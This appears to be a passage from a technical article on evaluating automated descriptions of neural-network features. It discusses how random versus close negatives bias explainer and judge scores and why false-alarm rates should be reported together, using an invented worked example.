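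An experiment on image search suggests that the source of the negatives can greatly affect a model's score. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested models that match images with captions. With ten random wrong answers, the models ranked the right answer first 85% to 96% of the time. With ten wrong answers that other models had found confusing, that fell to 41% to 74%. On a sample of 24 queries, accuracy was a further 6 to 46 points lower when the model being tested had selected the wrong answers itself. Mislabelling doesn't explain this further drop, because correcting the sample's labels after an expert check changed accuracy on the self-selected answers by only 2.1 points on average.

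The image-search numbers won't transfer to a judge that reads descriptions, because the two models work differently, but the design lesson probably will. If the same model selects the negatives and acts as the judge, the test may consist mostly of cases that model gets wrong. Selecting negatives with two or three unrelated similarity measures, and reporting each result, would show whether a ranking depends on the measure.

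### When the test resembles the explainer's prompt

Meissen and colleagues appear to have drawn their test negatives at random from the inactive images, the same way they drew the random negatives for their prompts. This probably gave random negatives an advantage over retrieved and generated ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

An explainer shown random negatives has the same task the judge will later perform, separating the positives from ordinary images. An explainer shown close negatives has a harder task, and doing it well adds little to the score on the random test. If close negatives lead it to write "blonde hair" instead of "pale skin", the F1 in the earlier example rises only from 0.95 to 1. If they lead it to omit something the positives share with their neighbours, as FALCON omitted "dog", the score on the random test may fall sharply.

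The evidence suggests any such advantage is modest. With GPT-4.1, generated counterfactuals still scored higher than random negatives on faces, even though the test should have favoured the random ones. In the text experiment by Movva and colleagues, prompts whose negatives matched the test did no better than the others. The match alone also wouldn't explain why retrieved negatives did worse than no negatives with GPT-4.1, unless the retrieved negatives made the explainer omit part of the concept or write something misleading.

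The same bias can work in the opposite direction. If a researcher uses a sentence-embedding search to find negatives for the explainer and then uses the same search to build the hard test, descriptions written with those negatives have an advantage. Agents that write their own controls may have the same advantage if they are then scored on similar controls.

A fair comparison needs two sets of descriptions, one written with random negatives and one with close negatives, and both sets should be scored on both kinds of test. If each set scores higher on the test that resembles its own prompt, the advantage comes mostly from that resemblance. If one set scores higher on both tests, it is probably better. Adding a test with close negatives from a search that neither explainer used, such as one based on decoder vectors, would improve the comparison. All the tests should use texts that no explainer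 has seen, because an explainer could otherwise score well by excluding particular examples.

### Reporting random and hard scores together

The two kinds of negative measure different errors, so neither score can replace the other. In an invented example, a feature fires on 0.1% of inputs, and two descriptions of it both fit every positive. Close neighbours make up 1% of the inactive inputs. Description A fits 20% of these neighbours and none of the other inactive inputs. Description B fits 5% of the neighbours and 1% of the other inactive inputs.

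| Measure | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with 100 random negatives | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| F1 with 100 close negatives | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Precision in the whole corpus | 33% | 9% |

A and B score almost the same on the random test, and B scores higher on the hard test. In the corpus, however, A is nearly four times as precise, because B's small error rate applies to 99 times as many inputs. B is still the better description for someone worried about confusions with close neighbours.

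The corpus figures come from weighting each false-alarm rate by the share of inactive inputs it applies to. If h is the share that are close neighbours, the overall rate is

f = h × f_close + (1 − h) × f_rest

For A, this is 0.01 × 20%, or 0.2%. For B, it is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1%, or 1.04%. The formula for precision then gives the last row.

This calculation works only if the close negatives are a random sample from a neighbourhood of known size, such as the 1% of inactive inputs most similar to the positives. Many methods use only the few closest examples, which are harder than the neighbourhood as a whole and so don't represent it. Estimating the false-alarm rate on the remaining inputs also takes a large sample. A hundred random negatives are too few to distinguish A's zero from B's 1%, since a description with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms on them.

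A useful report would therefore give the feature's frequency, the description's recall, and the false-alarm rates on random and close negatives, along with each sample's size and the rule for choosing the close negatives. Delisle and Tan already publish both AUROCs for every model. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on the balance of the test or on how readily the judge answers yes. For the same reason, readers can't calculate how often a description will be right in use from AUROC alone. They would also need the false-alarm rates.
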